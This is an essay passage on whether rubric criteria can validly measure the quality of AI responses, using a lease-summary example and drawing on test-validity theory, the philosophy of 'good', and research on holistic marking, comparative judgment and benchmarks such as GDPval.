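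Messick also wanted the scoring rule to match the way the parts of the construct fit together. He complained that an analysis of an algebra placement test did not address whether strength in some skills should make up for weakness in others. A lease rubric that ties A and B at 5 rests on the unexamined assumption that it should. He also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence, but held that harm counts against validity only if it comes from one of the two threats. If a housing charity rejected a chatbot because the rubric penalised plain language, the harm to the developer would count against the rubric's validity, but it would not if the charity rejected the chatbot for getting notice periods wrong.

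### Borsboom's realism

In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a much shorter definition, by which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract. Evidence can justify the belief that a test is valid, but it doesn't make the test valid. In *Valid for What?* (2021), Larroulet Philippi compares this to the difference between a true belief and a justified one, and argues that Messick's definition corresponds to justified belief. A rubric could therefore be valid even if nobody had checked it, or invalid even if it had passed every check anyone thought of.

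Under this definition, a rubric measures quality only if quality causes the scores, so correlation is not enough. This condition makes reasonable sense for a model, which may have a general ability to read documents accurately that causes it to meet criteria on thousands of leases. It makes less sense for a single summary, since being good doesn't cause a summary to state the notice period. A realist could say that the score on one summary measures how carefully the chatbot read that lease, but a careful reading can still produce a summary that isn't useful to the tenant.

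Larroulet Philippi argues that the causal condition must also specify how closely the score has to follow the attribute, and that neither extreme works. If every variation in the attribute must change the score and nothing else may change it, even the best intelligence test fails, because it has a finite number of questions and because mood and motivation affect the results. If only some variations in the attribute need to cause some variations in the score, even a distant effect of the attribute counts as a valid measure of it. A word count would then be a valid measure of care if careful chatbots wrote slightly longer summaries. Larroulet Philippi concludes that nobody can find the right point between these extremes without knowing what the measurement is for, because different purposes require instruments with different properties.

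### Kane's argument for a particular use

Purpose is central to the account of Michael Kane, who, like Messick, worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he argues that people validate an interpretation or use of scores, not the test itself. They write out the inferences that lead from the test-takers' responses to the conclusion, list what each inference assumes, and check whether those assumptions are plausible.

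Suppose a housing charity wants to choose a chatbot by its average score on the lease rubric. Its argument might run as follows:

1. The grader correctly decides which criteria each summary meets.
2. The chatbots would score about the same on other leases, and under another sensible list of criteria.
3. Tenants who read higher-scoring summaries understand their leases better.
4. The difference is large enough to justify choosing one chatbot over the other.

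HealthBench's comparison of its grader with physicians supports only the equivalent of step 1. The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench offers some support for step 2, because changing the criteria hardly changed the ranking of the models.

The main American professional bodies for testing have adopted a definition close to Kane's. Their joint *Standards* tie validity to the support for interpreting scores for a proposed use (Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this gives one name to two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether anyone should act on it. The charity's scores might accurately show how well tenants understand their leases and still be a poor reason to buy the winning chatbot if it costs ten times as much. Steps 3 and 4 do need different evidence, whether or not both are called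 validation.

According to Messick, a more practical weakness of Kane's approach is that the written argument may be incomplete or miss the point. A developer who writes the argument for its own benchmark has little reason to list the assumption most likely to fail.

### How AI benchmarks compare

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how far AI researchers follow this advice. They started with 46,114 articles from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly unsuitable ones, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445, each presenting a new or substantially modified benchmark. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each article. On 46 articles with two reviewers each, agreement corrected for chance averaged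 0.524, so the paper's percentages are approximate.

| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% of articles |
| Uses a contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Treats the thing measured as a composite of parts | 61.2% of articles |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% of articles |
| Compares the benchmark with others on similar subjects | 35.2% of articles |
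| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% of articles |

Together, the first two rows imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The 53.4% also reflects a loose standard, since the reviewers counted evidence such as the use of realistic tasks, or authors suggesting that their design better captured users' intentions. Probably few of these articles tested a network of predictions in Cronbach and Meehl's sense.

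The review is an imperfect guide to rubrics. Four-fifths of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact matching, and only 17.1% used a language model as a judge. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ended before HealthBench appeared. Still, rubric authors seem to need a definition more than the authors of exact-match benchmarks do, because they have to decide what a good answer contains instead of comparing responses with a correct one.

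Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks that measure different things. Desai and colleagues checked 48 benchmarks for this pattern, after excluding eight others with technical problems. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias", often ranked models quite differently. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other.

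The scoring method also mattered. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, both using a language model as judge predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did. In one analysis that divided benchmarks only into judge-scored and all others, sharing a subject made no detectable difference. Two rubric scores may therefore agree partly because language models graded both.

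### If there is no single trait to measure

This view assumes that there is such a thing as response quality for a rubric to measure, and there may not be. A response can be accurate, brief, kind, cautious and easy to act on, and improving one of these often makes another worse. For example, Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse at not refusing harmless ones. A single trait of "handling requests well" that raised both scores would not produce that result. Scores on capability benchmarks look more consistent with one general ability, but that ability would be a trait of models, not of individual responses.

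Weak correlations can't show that the trait doesn't exist, because the benchmarks may be bad or their authors may use the same word for different things, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. But if response quality is several different things under one name, Borsboom's first condition fails and no rubric can validly measure it.

One reply drops the claim that responses have a general quality and holds only that they have quality for a particular purpose. How well a summary prepares a particular tenant to leave in March without paying a fee is a fact about the summary and the tenant, whatever the rubric contains. A score based on the rubric can be wrong about this, and the tenant may later discover the error. Larroulet Philippi's argument gives this reply some support, although it is about how purposes affect an instrument's validity and presupposes that the attribute exists.

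Treating quality as fitness for a purpose makes broad averages harder to interpret. HealthBench combines conversations in which someone needs to go to hospital with others that test whether an explanation is clear, so its average measures fitness for a purpose only if someone's purpose requires that mixture. This view also leaves open whose purpose counts, since a tenant and a landlord could rank the same two summaries in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

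## The view that criteria count towards quality without settling it

A tenant who calls a lease summary good because it gives the notice period is citing a reason for that verdict, not a symptom of quality. The tenant could still accept that reason and reject the summary because something else in it is wrong. Several philosophers have thought that words of praise often work like this. They ask whether "this response meets the criteria" entails "this response is good", meaning that the first statement cannot be true while the second is false.

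### Urmson's apples

The Oxford philosopher J. O. Urmson approached the question in *On grading* (1950) by comparing praise with the sorting of apples. "Super" was a real grade, which Hansard (1959), the record of the British Parliament, lists above Extra Fancy, Fancy and Domestic in a 1935 scheme. An apple gets the label by having a certain size, ripeness and colour.

The American philosopher Brand Blanshard sets out Urmson's theory in *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism*. Urmson thought that "good" has the same sense when applied to apples, guns, cricketers and men, but that the criteria for applying it differ. Most disagreements are therefore easy to settle. If two people share their criteria for a good man but disagree about Jones because one of them has heard that he doesn't pay his debts, evidence that he does should end the argument.

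But Urmson denied that the label means the criteria. He also denied that the features entail goodness in some way that goes beyond definition, or that they merely cause a feeling of approval. He thought that applying the label is an act in which the grader chooses the thing and undertakes to choose similar things in similar situations. Someone who had never heard of grades could completely describe an apple's size and colour without grading it.

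People can also disagree about the criteria. When a member of Parliament asked for the apple grades to be changed, the minister replied that they rested on the advice of a committee of growers, wholesalers and retailers, and that he would refer proposals from their associations to the committee (Hansard, 1955). A communist and a democrat who disagree about what makes a good man have no such committee. They can't settle it by asking which criteria are morally better, since moral criteria are what they disagree about, and Urmson conceded that there is "no ultimate court of appeal, no umpire". He still thought that nearly everyone would call a moral code more enlightened if the people living under it were healthier, wealthier and happier.

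Blanshard found this view unstable. If calling something good is an act of choice, it is neither true nor false, and no evidence can count for or against it. Choosing the criteria would then be an act of choice too, and the appeal to health and happiness would support nothing. But if "these are the right criteria" is a judgment that can be correct, it is hard to see why "this is good" isn't one too. Anyone who checks a grader's verdicts against physicians' verdicts assumes that a verdict can be mistaken, and so already agrees with Blanshard.

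Urmson's theory also prompted the question whether people can grade without criteria. Paul Taylor took it up in *Can we grade without criteria?* (1962), and Douglas Browning returned to it in the same journal a year later. Georg Henrik von Wright's cases in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness* help to answer it. One man prefers a carving knife because it is sharper and so cuts more smoothly. Another finds that a knife cuts more smoothly but has no idea why. He is grading without a list of features, but he has a standard, the smooth cut, and he could be wrong about whether the knife meets it. A third man just likes the knife, perhaps because it was his grandfather's. Von Wright says this man is only expressing a preference, since there is nothing for him to be mistaken about.

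So a grader can judge without a list of criteria, as long as there is something the object could fail to do. An expert who prefers one summary and can't explain why might resemble either the second man or the third. Von Wright admits the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Asking the expert for reasons may not help, but it would help to check whether tenants do better with the summaries the expert prefers.

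### Hare on commending

R. M. Hare, another Oxford philosopher, gave the best-known argument against equating "good" with a list of features. He thought people use the word mainly to commend, that is, to guide choices. His argument in *The Language of Morals* (1952) concerns pictures, but it applies equally to summaries. Let C be any set of features, such as the six facts in the lease rubric.

1. Assume that "good summary" means "summary that has C".
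2. Then "a summary that has C is good" means "a summary that has C has C".
3. Nobody can commend a summary by saying that it has the features it has.
4. But people do commend summaries for having C, and they use the sentence in step 2 to do it.
5. So "good summary" does not mean "summary that has C".

Adding criteria to the list doesn't help, because the same argument applies to any list. If "good" meant "scores 10 out of 10", a developer who told customers that the summaries that scored 10 were good would be telling them only that those summaries had scored 10.

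The argument is about what "good" means, so someone could accept it and still hold that being a good summary consists in having C. Water is H₂O, even though "water" did not mean "H₂O" to people who had never heard of hydrogen. But chemists had to find evidence that water is H₂O. Someone who defends the rubric this way also needs evidence, and can no longer say that the rubric is right by definition.

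### Geach and Foot on good knives

Hare's opponents thought he had separated "good" too sharply from the facts. Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, begins with grammar. Two observers can together establish that a distant object is a red car if one sees that it is red and the other, who is colour-blind but has sharper eyes, sees that it is a car. They could not establish that it is a good car by combining separate observations that it is good and that it is a car. "Good" behaves more like "big". A big flea is not a big animal, because "flea" supplies the standard of size. Geach calls such adjectives attributive and concludes that a thing can be good only as a thing of some kind.

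Hare's side had argued that if "good" described things, it would have to describe knives in one way and stomachs in another, which would make it hopelessly ambiguous. Geach replies that the square of 2 is the double of 2 and the square of 3 is the treble of 3, yet "square of" is not ambiguous between "double of" and "treble of". It has one meaning, which gives a definite result for each number. In the same way, "good" has one meaning, which gives a definite standard once someone supplies the noun. If Geach is right, the lack of a single rubric for all good answers is not evidence that quality is a matter of taste.

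Geach also denies that "good" is primarily a word for commending. A person who calls someone a good burglar isn't usually recommending the burglar. Someone who understood cricket but cared nothing for it could say what makes a good batting wicket. *Meaning and Deeds*, which defends Hare's side, replies that commending is central to the meaning of "good", and notes that everyone in the dispute accepts that people commend things by calling them good. If Geach is right, a grader applying a rubric needs to understand what tenants want from a summary, but doesn't have to want it too.

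In *Moral Arguments* (1958), Philippa Foot takes the argument further with the word "rude", which condemns behaviour but also has factual conditions. Behaviour is rude, roughly, if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone who agrees that a remark did this can't deny that it was rude, though they can refuse to use the word at all. Foot doubts that one person's judgment that something is good could be as well-founded as another's judgment that it is bad. *Natural Goodness* (2001) extends Geach's idea to living things. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots, so shallow roots are a defect regardless of anyone's attitude to oaks.

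Foot's example shows that facts can entail an evaluation. But "rude" is a narrow word, and a rude remark may still be a good thing to say to a bully. A grader also couldn't easily use a checklist of phrases to identify which remarks show a lack of respect.

### Whether "good answer" works like "good knife"

Geach argued that some nouns, such as "event", are too empty to supply a standard of goodness. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, and Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good event. "Response" looks nearly as empty, since it covers anything a model might produce. "Good response" has a standard only when someone specifies what the response is to.

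With some requests that is enough. "When does my lease end?" has an obvious purpose, and an answer with the wrong date is bad. Other requests have several purposes. Von Wright describes a carving knife that cuts mutton well and pork badly. People may say it is both good and not good, or they may divide carving knives into two kinds and call it a good mutton knife. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a headache is serious may want to know whether to go to hospital, and may also want to calm down. A response could serve one purpose and not the other. The words of the question don't determine how much each purpose matters, so two graders could disagree about the response without either misunderstanding "good" or "answer".

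A noun can also mislead by setting the wrong standard of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a well-made plastic spoon may be good for a piece of plastic without being a particularly good spoon. Likewise, a summary may be good for a small model that runs on a phone but still be a poor summary of a lease.

Even when a thing has one clear purpose, its name doesn't tell us which features make it good. In von Wright's example, a man wants his slices of meat as smooth as possible, so it follows logically that a knife that cuts more smoothly is better for him. But the link between a sharp blade and a smooth cut is causal, and it might not hold for every material. Sharpness is no particular advantage for cutting the pages of a book. A rubric that gave knives points for sharpness would therefore depend on a causal claim that could be false.

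The lease rubric has the same two links. If the purpose is to let tenants know what binds them, a summary that does this better is a better summary. Whether stating the notice period helps tenants know this depends on the lease, the tenant and the rest of the summary. Geach and Foot can therefore be right that "good lease summary" sets a factual standard, even if including the six facts doesn't guarantee that a summary meets it.

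### Sibley on features that never suffice

Frank Sibley argued that for some words of appraisal no list of plain features is ever enough. Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, is about terms such as "delicate", "balanced" and "garish", which people need taste or perceptiveness to apply. He compares them with words that plain facts govern more closely:

| Word | What plain facts can establish |
|---|---|
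| square | Four equal sides and four right angles are necessary and sufficient |
| intelligent | No single ability is necessary, but enough abilities from an open-ended list are sufficient |
| contract | Offer and acceptance are sufficient unless something voids them, such as fraud, duress or lunacy |
| delicate | Some features can rule the word out, but no set of features is sufficient |

Concepts like "contract" are "defeasible", a term Sibley takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Nobody can list everything that might void a contract, but once a lawyer knows that nothing voids a particular one, offer and acceptance are enough to establish that it is valid.

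Sibley thought that even this fails for "delicate". A person may learn that a vase is pale, slim and gently curved, with nothing heavy or angular about it, then see it and find it insipid or even without any particular character. Some descriptions do rule a quality out. A painting that consists solely of a few very pale bars on a pale ground cannot be garish. The word "solely" matters, because a painting may have a lot of pale colour and still be garish.

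Rubrics contain many words of this kind. A chatbot might address the tenant by name, thank them for their question and end by offering more help. All three are typical of warm writing, but also of sales letters. If a rubric replaces "has a warm tone" with those three items, graders will probably agree more often, but a response could have all three and still not seem warm to the tenant. If the rubric keeps "has a warm tone", graders can apply that criterion only by reading the response as a whole.

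For Sibley, whether anything follows about a work's overall merit was a separate question. Kulka, in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009), takes up that question, explicitly as a devil's advocate, and limits Sibley's claim. Descriptive terms can follow from features, since a short description of towers, pointed arches and flying buttresses can show that a cathedral is Gothic. Negative evaluations often can too. Only positive evaluations, such as "beautiful", cannot be inferred from any list of features.

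If AI responses are like artworks in this respect, a rubric can show more reliably that a response is bad than that it is good. A summary written entirely in a language the tenant can't read fails the tenant, whatever facts it contains, but no equally short description guarantees success. The comparison with art has limits, though, because getting the notice period right clearly raises the chance that a summary is useful, much as being good at chess counts towards being intelligent.

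### Ross and Dancy on reasons that can lose

Moral philosophers have a more exact vocabulary for features that count without settling the matter. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that keeping promises, repairing harm and helping others are *prima facie* duties. Keeping a promise always counts in an act's favour, but a weightier duty may outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise to help the victims of an accident. The promise still counts for something, which is why the person should feel some regret and make it up to the friend. Ross offered no general formula for comparing the duties, so people have to consider each situation and judge.

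Geach objected that Ross would allow a court to punish an innocent man if the nation's survival required it, and he preferred a morality in which some acts are simply bad. Rubric writers can similarly treat an invented term in a lease summary either as a serious fault that the summary's strengths might outweigh or as one that makes the summary unacceptable.

Jonathan Dancy, who denies that morality depends on general principles, rejects Ross's "always". He thinks a feature that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I then learn that you had stolen it from the library, I have no reason to return it to you, not even a weak one that the library's claim outweighs.

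The lease rubric can go wrong in both ways. If a summary states the notice period correctly but also reveals the previous tenant's bank details, the correct notice period still counts in the summary's favor, as Ross would expect. But if the tenant has pasted an old lease and mentions in a later message that a new one replaced it last year, stating the old notice period correctly may do harm, because the tenant might rely on it.

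A defender of Ross can reply that the rubric described the feature carelessly, and that stating the notice period that binds the tenant always counts in favour of a summary, just as having borrowed a book from its rightful owner counts in favour of returning it. Dancy answers that some further circumstance could stop even this more carefully described feature from counting in favour. A single example can't settle the dispute, which is about whether a description can ever be made precise enough to need no further correction. The dispute matters less for a rubric that experts write for one conversation, because they can see most of the circumstances, than for a criterion that a benchmark applies to thousands of conversations. But even in a single conversation, the rest of the response can change what a feature contributes, which is a problem for scoring by adding up points.

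### The "nothing else is wrong" clause

If the criteria entailed quality, no further fact could cancel the result. Every square has four sides, and learning that a square is blue or made of tin doesn't change this. Writing C for "the response meets all the criteria", G for "the response is good", D for any additional fact and ⊨ for "entails":

$$\text{if } C \models G, \text{ then } (C \wedge D) \models G \text{ for every } D$$

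A single D that makes a response bad despite C therefore refutes the entailment. For example, a summary might state all six facts in the lease rubric and invent nothing, but advise the tenant to stop paying rent until the landlord repaints the hall. It meets the criteria but is not good, so C does not entail G. C still supports G, because someone who knows only that a summary has full marks has good reason to expect it to be useful. That support is defeasible, meaning that further information can remove it.

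The author can add a penalty for bad legal advice, but a summary might still insult the tenant or bury the six facts in forty pages about the history of leases. Repairing the rubric after each example doesn't prove that the repairs would never end, but anyone who claims the list is now complete has to explain why no further defeater is possible. That is very hard for open-ended requests.

An obvious remedy is to add a final condition, N, that nothing else is wrong with the response. This covers everything the author didn't foresee, and C and N together seem to entail G. Sibley's characterless vase suggests that N must be slightly stronger, since a response can have no identifiable fault and still lack something it needs. If N also requires that nothing important is missing, C and N together entail G.

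However, a grader can't check N the way they would check for a deposit. Like the criterion "tells this tenant what they need to know", N requires an overall judgment, in this case because the grader has to recognise faults that nobody listed. The rubric now includes that judgment as one yes-or-no item. The other items may help the grader reach it, but they no longer replace it.

Real grading standards contain open-ended clauses. In the USDA's *Apple Grades & Standards*, a U.S. Extra Fancy apple must be free from injury by bruises, sunburn, hail, insects "or other means". The European *Regulation (EEC) No 1641/71 of the Commission of 27 July 1971* requires its top class of apples and pears to have the typical shape, size and colouring, and also to be of "superlative quality". It tolerates very slight skin defects only if they don't impair the quality. Because these criteria themselves refer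 to quality, an inspector couldn't learn from them what quality is. The American clause is easier to apply because it limits the unlisted faults to injuries, and inspectors know what an injured apple looks like.

Rubric writers can limit N in the same way, for example to "contains no other false statement about the lease", which a grader can check against the lease. But the narrower clause no longer guarantees quality, since the forty-page history may contain no false statements.

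### Why quality can depend on features without following from a list

It may seem inconsistent to say that a response's quality depends entirely on its features but that no list of features entails it. Kulka reports that the philosopher Eddy Zemach raised this objection against Sibley. Zemach argued that if a painting's delicacy depends on its lines and colours, some combination of lines and colours must be sufficient for delicacy.

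Kulka answers by distinguishing a full description from a partial one. A full description of a painting, which gives the colour of every point, determines whether the painting is delicate, because anything that fits the description is a perfect copy. But it provides no rule for judging other paintings, since "Whatever is exactly like this painting is delicate" means only that this painting is delicate.

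The same holds for summaries. Two identical summaries given to tenants in identical situations must be equally good, and that is enough for quality to depend wholly on the features of the response and its circumstances. A rubric describes a summary only partly, so many different summaries fit it, some good and some bad.

A nearly complete description does not make the verdict nearly certain either. Kulka imagines someone twisting the mouth of the *Mona Lisa* and making her cross-eyed. More than 99% of the points would keep their colour, but the painting would be ruined. In a lease summary, one misplaced "not" can lead a tenant to believe wrongly that they may leave in March.

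Language models build responses from a fixed stock of text fragments, so the number of possible responses of any given length is finite. With 100,000 fragments, there are $100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$ possible responses that are 1,000 fragments long. A complete list of the good ones for one tenant and one lease could therefore exist in principle, and being on it would guarantee that a response was good. But unless the people compiling it already had a rule that separated good summaries from bad ones, they would have to read each response and judge it as a whole before adding it.

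## The view that judgment of the whole comes first

According to Sadler, an Australian researcher on university assessment, experienced markers usually judge an essay as a whole rather than building a verdict from a list of criteria, even when they have a rubric in front of them. They use criteria mainly to explain the verdict. On this view, we find out whether a response is good by having a competent judge read all of it.

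### What markers do with criteria

Sadler supports this with six observations about marking, which he refined in conversations with academics. He gives no figures for how common the six are.

Markers usually form a view of the whole essay while noticing particular strengths and faults, and work out the criterion scores afterwards, rather than reading the essay once for each criterion. Sadler cites a 1963 account of beginners marking school compositions, who chose a total from their general impression and then divided the points among the categories to match it. Bloxham found something similar in *Investigating the mismatch between the policy and practice of assessment judgement*, in which 25 university tutors thought aloud as they marked. They rarely mentioned the criteria while reading, though many checked the grade against them at the end. One tutor had thought all along that an essay deserved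 an upper second, and opened the faculty's grade descriptions only when wondering whether it might be a First.

A marker's overall judgment sometimes differs from the total of the criterion scores. Suppose an essay strikes a marker as brilliant but earns 7 out of 10 on each of four criteria, for a total of 28 out of 40. Some markers accept the total. Others trust their overall judgment more and raise the criterion scores until the total matches it. They are reluctant to admit this to students or colleagues because it looks like fudging. The opposite mismatch occurs when an essay does well on every criterion but still seems mediocre.

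The marker may know exactly why the results differ, because the work has a decisive quality that isn't on the list. For example, a chatbot might notice that two clauses of a lease contradict each other, but no criterion in the rubric covers this. A teacher in this position can't reward the quality without breaking an implicit promise to use only the published criteria, and can't explain the lower grade without admitting that the list was incomplete.

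Criteria that seem distinct when written down can also overlap in use. A marker who has scored an essay's argument and coherence may have nothing left to score under "organisation". Teachers also choose different lists of criteria for the same kind of work. The same essay could earn different grades if one list includes originality and another includes referencing instead, yet Sadler finds that people seldom ask which list is better.

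Finally, markers can agree on a grade but disagree about the reasons for it. One might give an essay 8 for argument and 5 for style, and another 5 for argument and 8 for style, so the student gets the same total from both but opposite advice. This disagreement is a problem for an AI developer who uses criterion scores to find a model's weaknesses, but less so for one who only wants to rank models.

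These observations describe what markers do, but they don't show that the overall judgment is the better one. A marker who alters criterion scores to fit an overall impression might be correcting for a bad rubric or giving in to a prejudice.

### Indeterminacy and tacit knowledge

Sadler thinks clearer criteria would not solve these problems. He calls the fault indeterminacy to distinguish it from vagueness, which more information can fix. If graders disagree about "states the notice period", for example, the author can specify that a summary must give the number of weeks and the date they run from. But a summary that does this and also tells the tenant to stop paying rent will still get full marks. A grading system is indeterminate, in Sadler's sense, if its criteria and combination rule can't produce a fully valid grade for every piece of work, however clear each criterion is. Someone then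 has to change the system or bring in a judgment from outside it.

One cause is that any list of criteria leaves some out. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had gathered more than 50 from such lists and thought there were others. Some essays will be unusually good or bad in a way that the chosen criteria don't cover. This argument is weaker for AI grading, since a language model can check 50 criteria without getting tired. But Sadler argues that the more finely people divide quality, the harder it is to combine the parts into a judgment of the whole.

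A longer list of criteria wouldn't help with standards that experts can't put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to tip left turns the handlebars left, but most cyclists couldn't state that rule and didn't learn to ride by following it. Sadler thinks people acquire some standards of quality similarly, through shared experience. Bloxham's tutors described their own standards as "absorbed", "subliminal" and "rooted in my mind".

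The cycling example also suggests a limit to the argument. Physicists can state the rule that cyclists can't, so an expert's inability to state a standard doesn't show that nobody could. Sadler claims only that some criteria may be impossible to express even in principle. His practical point doesn't depend on that possibility, because a rubric can't include a standard until someone has put it into words.

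### Comparing pairs instead of giving marks

Evaluators can still collect experts' verdicts without asking them to state their standards. In comparative judgment, judges say only which of two pieces of work is better. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory in 1927. *Comparative Judgement* (2023), from the English exam board AQA, compares the method to judging height, where people are unlikely to guess someone's height correctly but can nearly always tell which of two people is taller.

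In *Let's stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004) proposed that exam boards use this method instead of marks. He objected that marking replaces one large judgment with many tiny ones, and that nobody has a good reason to expect the tiny ones to add up to the large one. Marking also distorts exams, because examiners avoid worthwhile questions if hundreds of markers couldn't score the answers consistently. In his view, written descriptions of each grade don't solve the problem, because a marker who reads "clear argument" has to imagine an essay that fits, and different markers imagine different essays.

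Comparing removes one source of disagreement. Suppose judge $j$ sees a piece of work of quality $q$ as being worth $q - s_j$, where $s_j$ is how harsh that judge is. Then the harshness cancels out:

$$(q_A - s_j) - (q_B - s_j) = q_A - q_B$$

A harsh judge and a lenient one should therefore prefer the same essay. But if one cares mostly about accuracy and the other about style, they see different values of $q$, and the subtraction doesn't remove that difference.

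To turn the choices into a ranking, a computer finds the quality values that make the judges' choices most probable. It usually assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\,q_A - q_B}}{1 + e^{\,q_A - q_B}}$$

Suppose judges prefer summary A to summary B in three comparisons out of four, and prefer B to C in three out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 both times, so each gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 units. A is then about 2.2 units above C, and the formula predicts that judges would prefer A to C nine times out of ten, although nobody has compared them.

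*Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) applied the method to 564 geography essays, with 23 teachers and examiners as judges. Comparing every essay with every other would have taken 158,766 comparisons. Adaptive versions need far fewer because they use early results to pair essays of similar standard, as some chess tournaments pair winners with winners. A comparison is most informative when both essays are equally likely to win. If one has a 90% chance of winning, Pollitt calculates that the comparison provides only 36% as much information.

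The study reported a reliability of 0.97 for the ranking. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment later ran simulations and argued that adaptive pairing inflates such figures. Even a perfectly stable ranking could be wrong. In *Five go marking an exam question*, 12 judges compared 64 exam scripts consistently, but their results agreed poorly with the marks the scripts had already received. The article attributes some of the differences to tired markers, but the worst to inadequate criteria for the judges. So people who only compare pieces of work may still need guidance on what to look for.

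### Professionals comparing AI work

OpenAI made expert comparison the main measure in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, equalled or beat the human expert's 47.6% of the time.

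The graders also wrote detailed justifications, and the team sorted these to find out why models lost. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions. The team thus took its list of faults from the graders' explanations rather than writing one beforehand, which is close to what Sadler recommends.

However, the professionals often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored matching verdicts as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie paired with a win or loss as 0.5. The experts' agreement averaged 71% on that scale, compared with the 50% expected if graders chose wins and losses at random. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, since experts could have recognised some models by their style, such as the frequent em dashes in OpenAI's responses.

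Ranking two pieces of work also doesn't show how bad the losing one was. The team asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing work. They most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert thought the model's work was better. Someone deciding whether to send a document to a client needs to know which of these applies.

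Expert time is expensive, so later work on the same tasks has used language models as judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare each AI system's work with an expert's. Gemini's verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. GDPval's experts agreed with one another at roughly the same rate, although the sample is small and the two figures count ties differently.

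GDPval has since become less prominent. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its model GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, dropped its version of GDPval from its main index in October 2026. It kept AA-Briefcase, a test built on long office projects, which it grades with both a rubric and pairwise comparisons.

### How much unaided readers disagree

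Researchers knew long before AI evaluation that markers who rely on overall judgment disagree a great deal. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale, by their own standards. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.

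The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for only about 10% of the variation in another's. This is stronger evidence of disagreement than the spread of grades, because with so many readers, a few eccentric ones could have caused much of that spread. Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation to chance or to individual readers' preferences. They also found a core of agreement about merit, and five "schools of thought" that explained most of the systematic differences.

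The study was designed to expose disagreement, and few colleges would choose such a mixed panel. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had found considerable agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays. But people in the same field can also differ sharply. In a second study, Bloxham gave 24 experienced assessors from 20 British universities five pieces of work in their own subject. Five psychologists ranked the five psychology essays, and two of the essays were each ranked first by one psychologist and last by another. All the work was near a grade boundary, where disagreement is most likely.

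Pooling verdicts makes grades much more reliable. The formula for internal consistency also works with readers in place of test items. If the average correlation between readers is 0.31, the average grade from ten readers has a reliability of 0.82, and the average from 53 has a reliability of 0.96. The 0.96 is about as high as the figure for the geography essays, so much of comparative judgment's reliability may come from the number of verdicts it combines. But an average over five schools of thought could be very stable without matching anyone's idea of good writing.

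Most students get one or two markers, not 53. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and what it measures can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For a single reader with a reliability of 0.31, that limit is about 0.56, even if the whole panel's average measured quality perfectly.

### What rubrics improve

Schools took up analytic scoring mainly because of this unreliability. Sadler traces the idea to the British psychologist Cyril Burt in 1920 and reports that its original aim was to make markers of school compositions more consistent. Diederich later produced an analytic scale for student essays, in 1966. Haswell discusses both the scale and the earlier study in *Paul B. Diederich?*.

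Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in 2007. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when the rubrics are analytic and topic-specific and markers also get examples or training. They did not find that using a rubric in itself makes judgments more valid. *A review of rubric use in higher education* likewise reports that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, and recommends that researchers pay more attention to validity.

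Sadler could accept both findings. Markers who check the same short list will tend to agree more, whether or not the list contains everything that matters. He concedes that traditional overall marking isn't good enough, because tiredness, the quality of the previous essay, the marker's opinion of the student, and bias about race or gender all affect it. He adds that many of these influences probably affect judgments on single criteria too.

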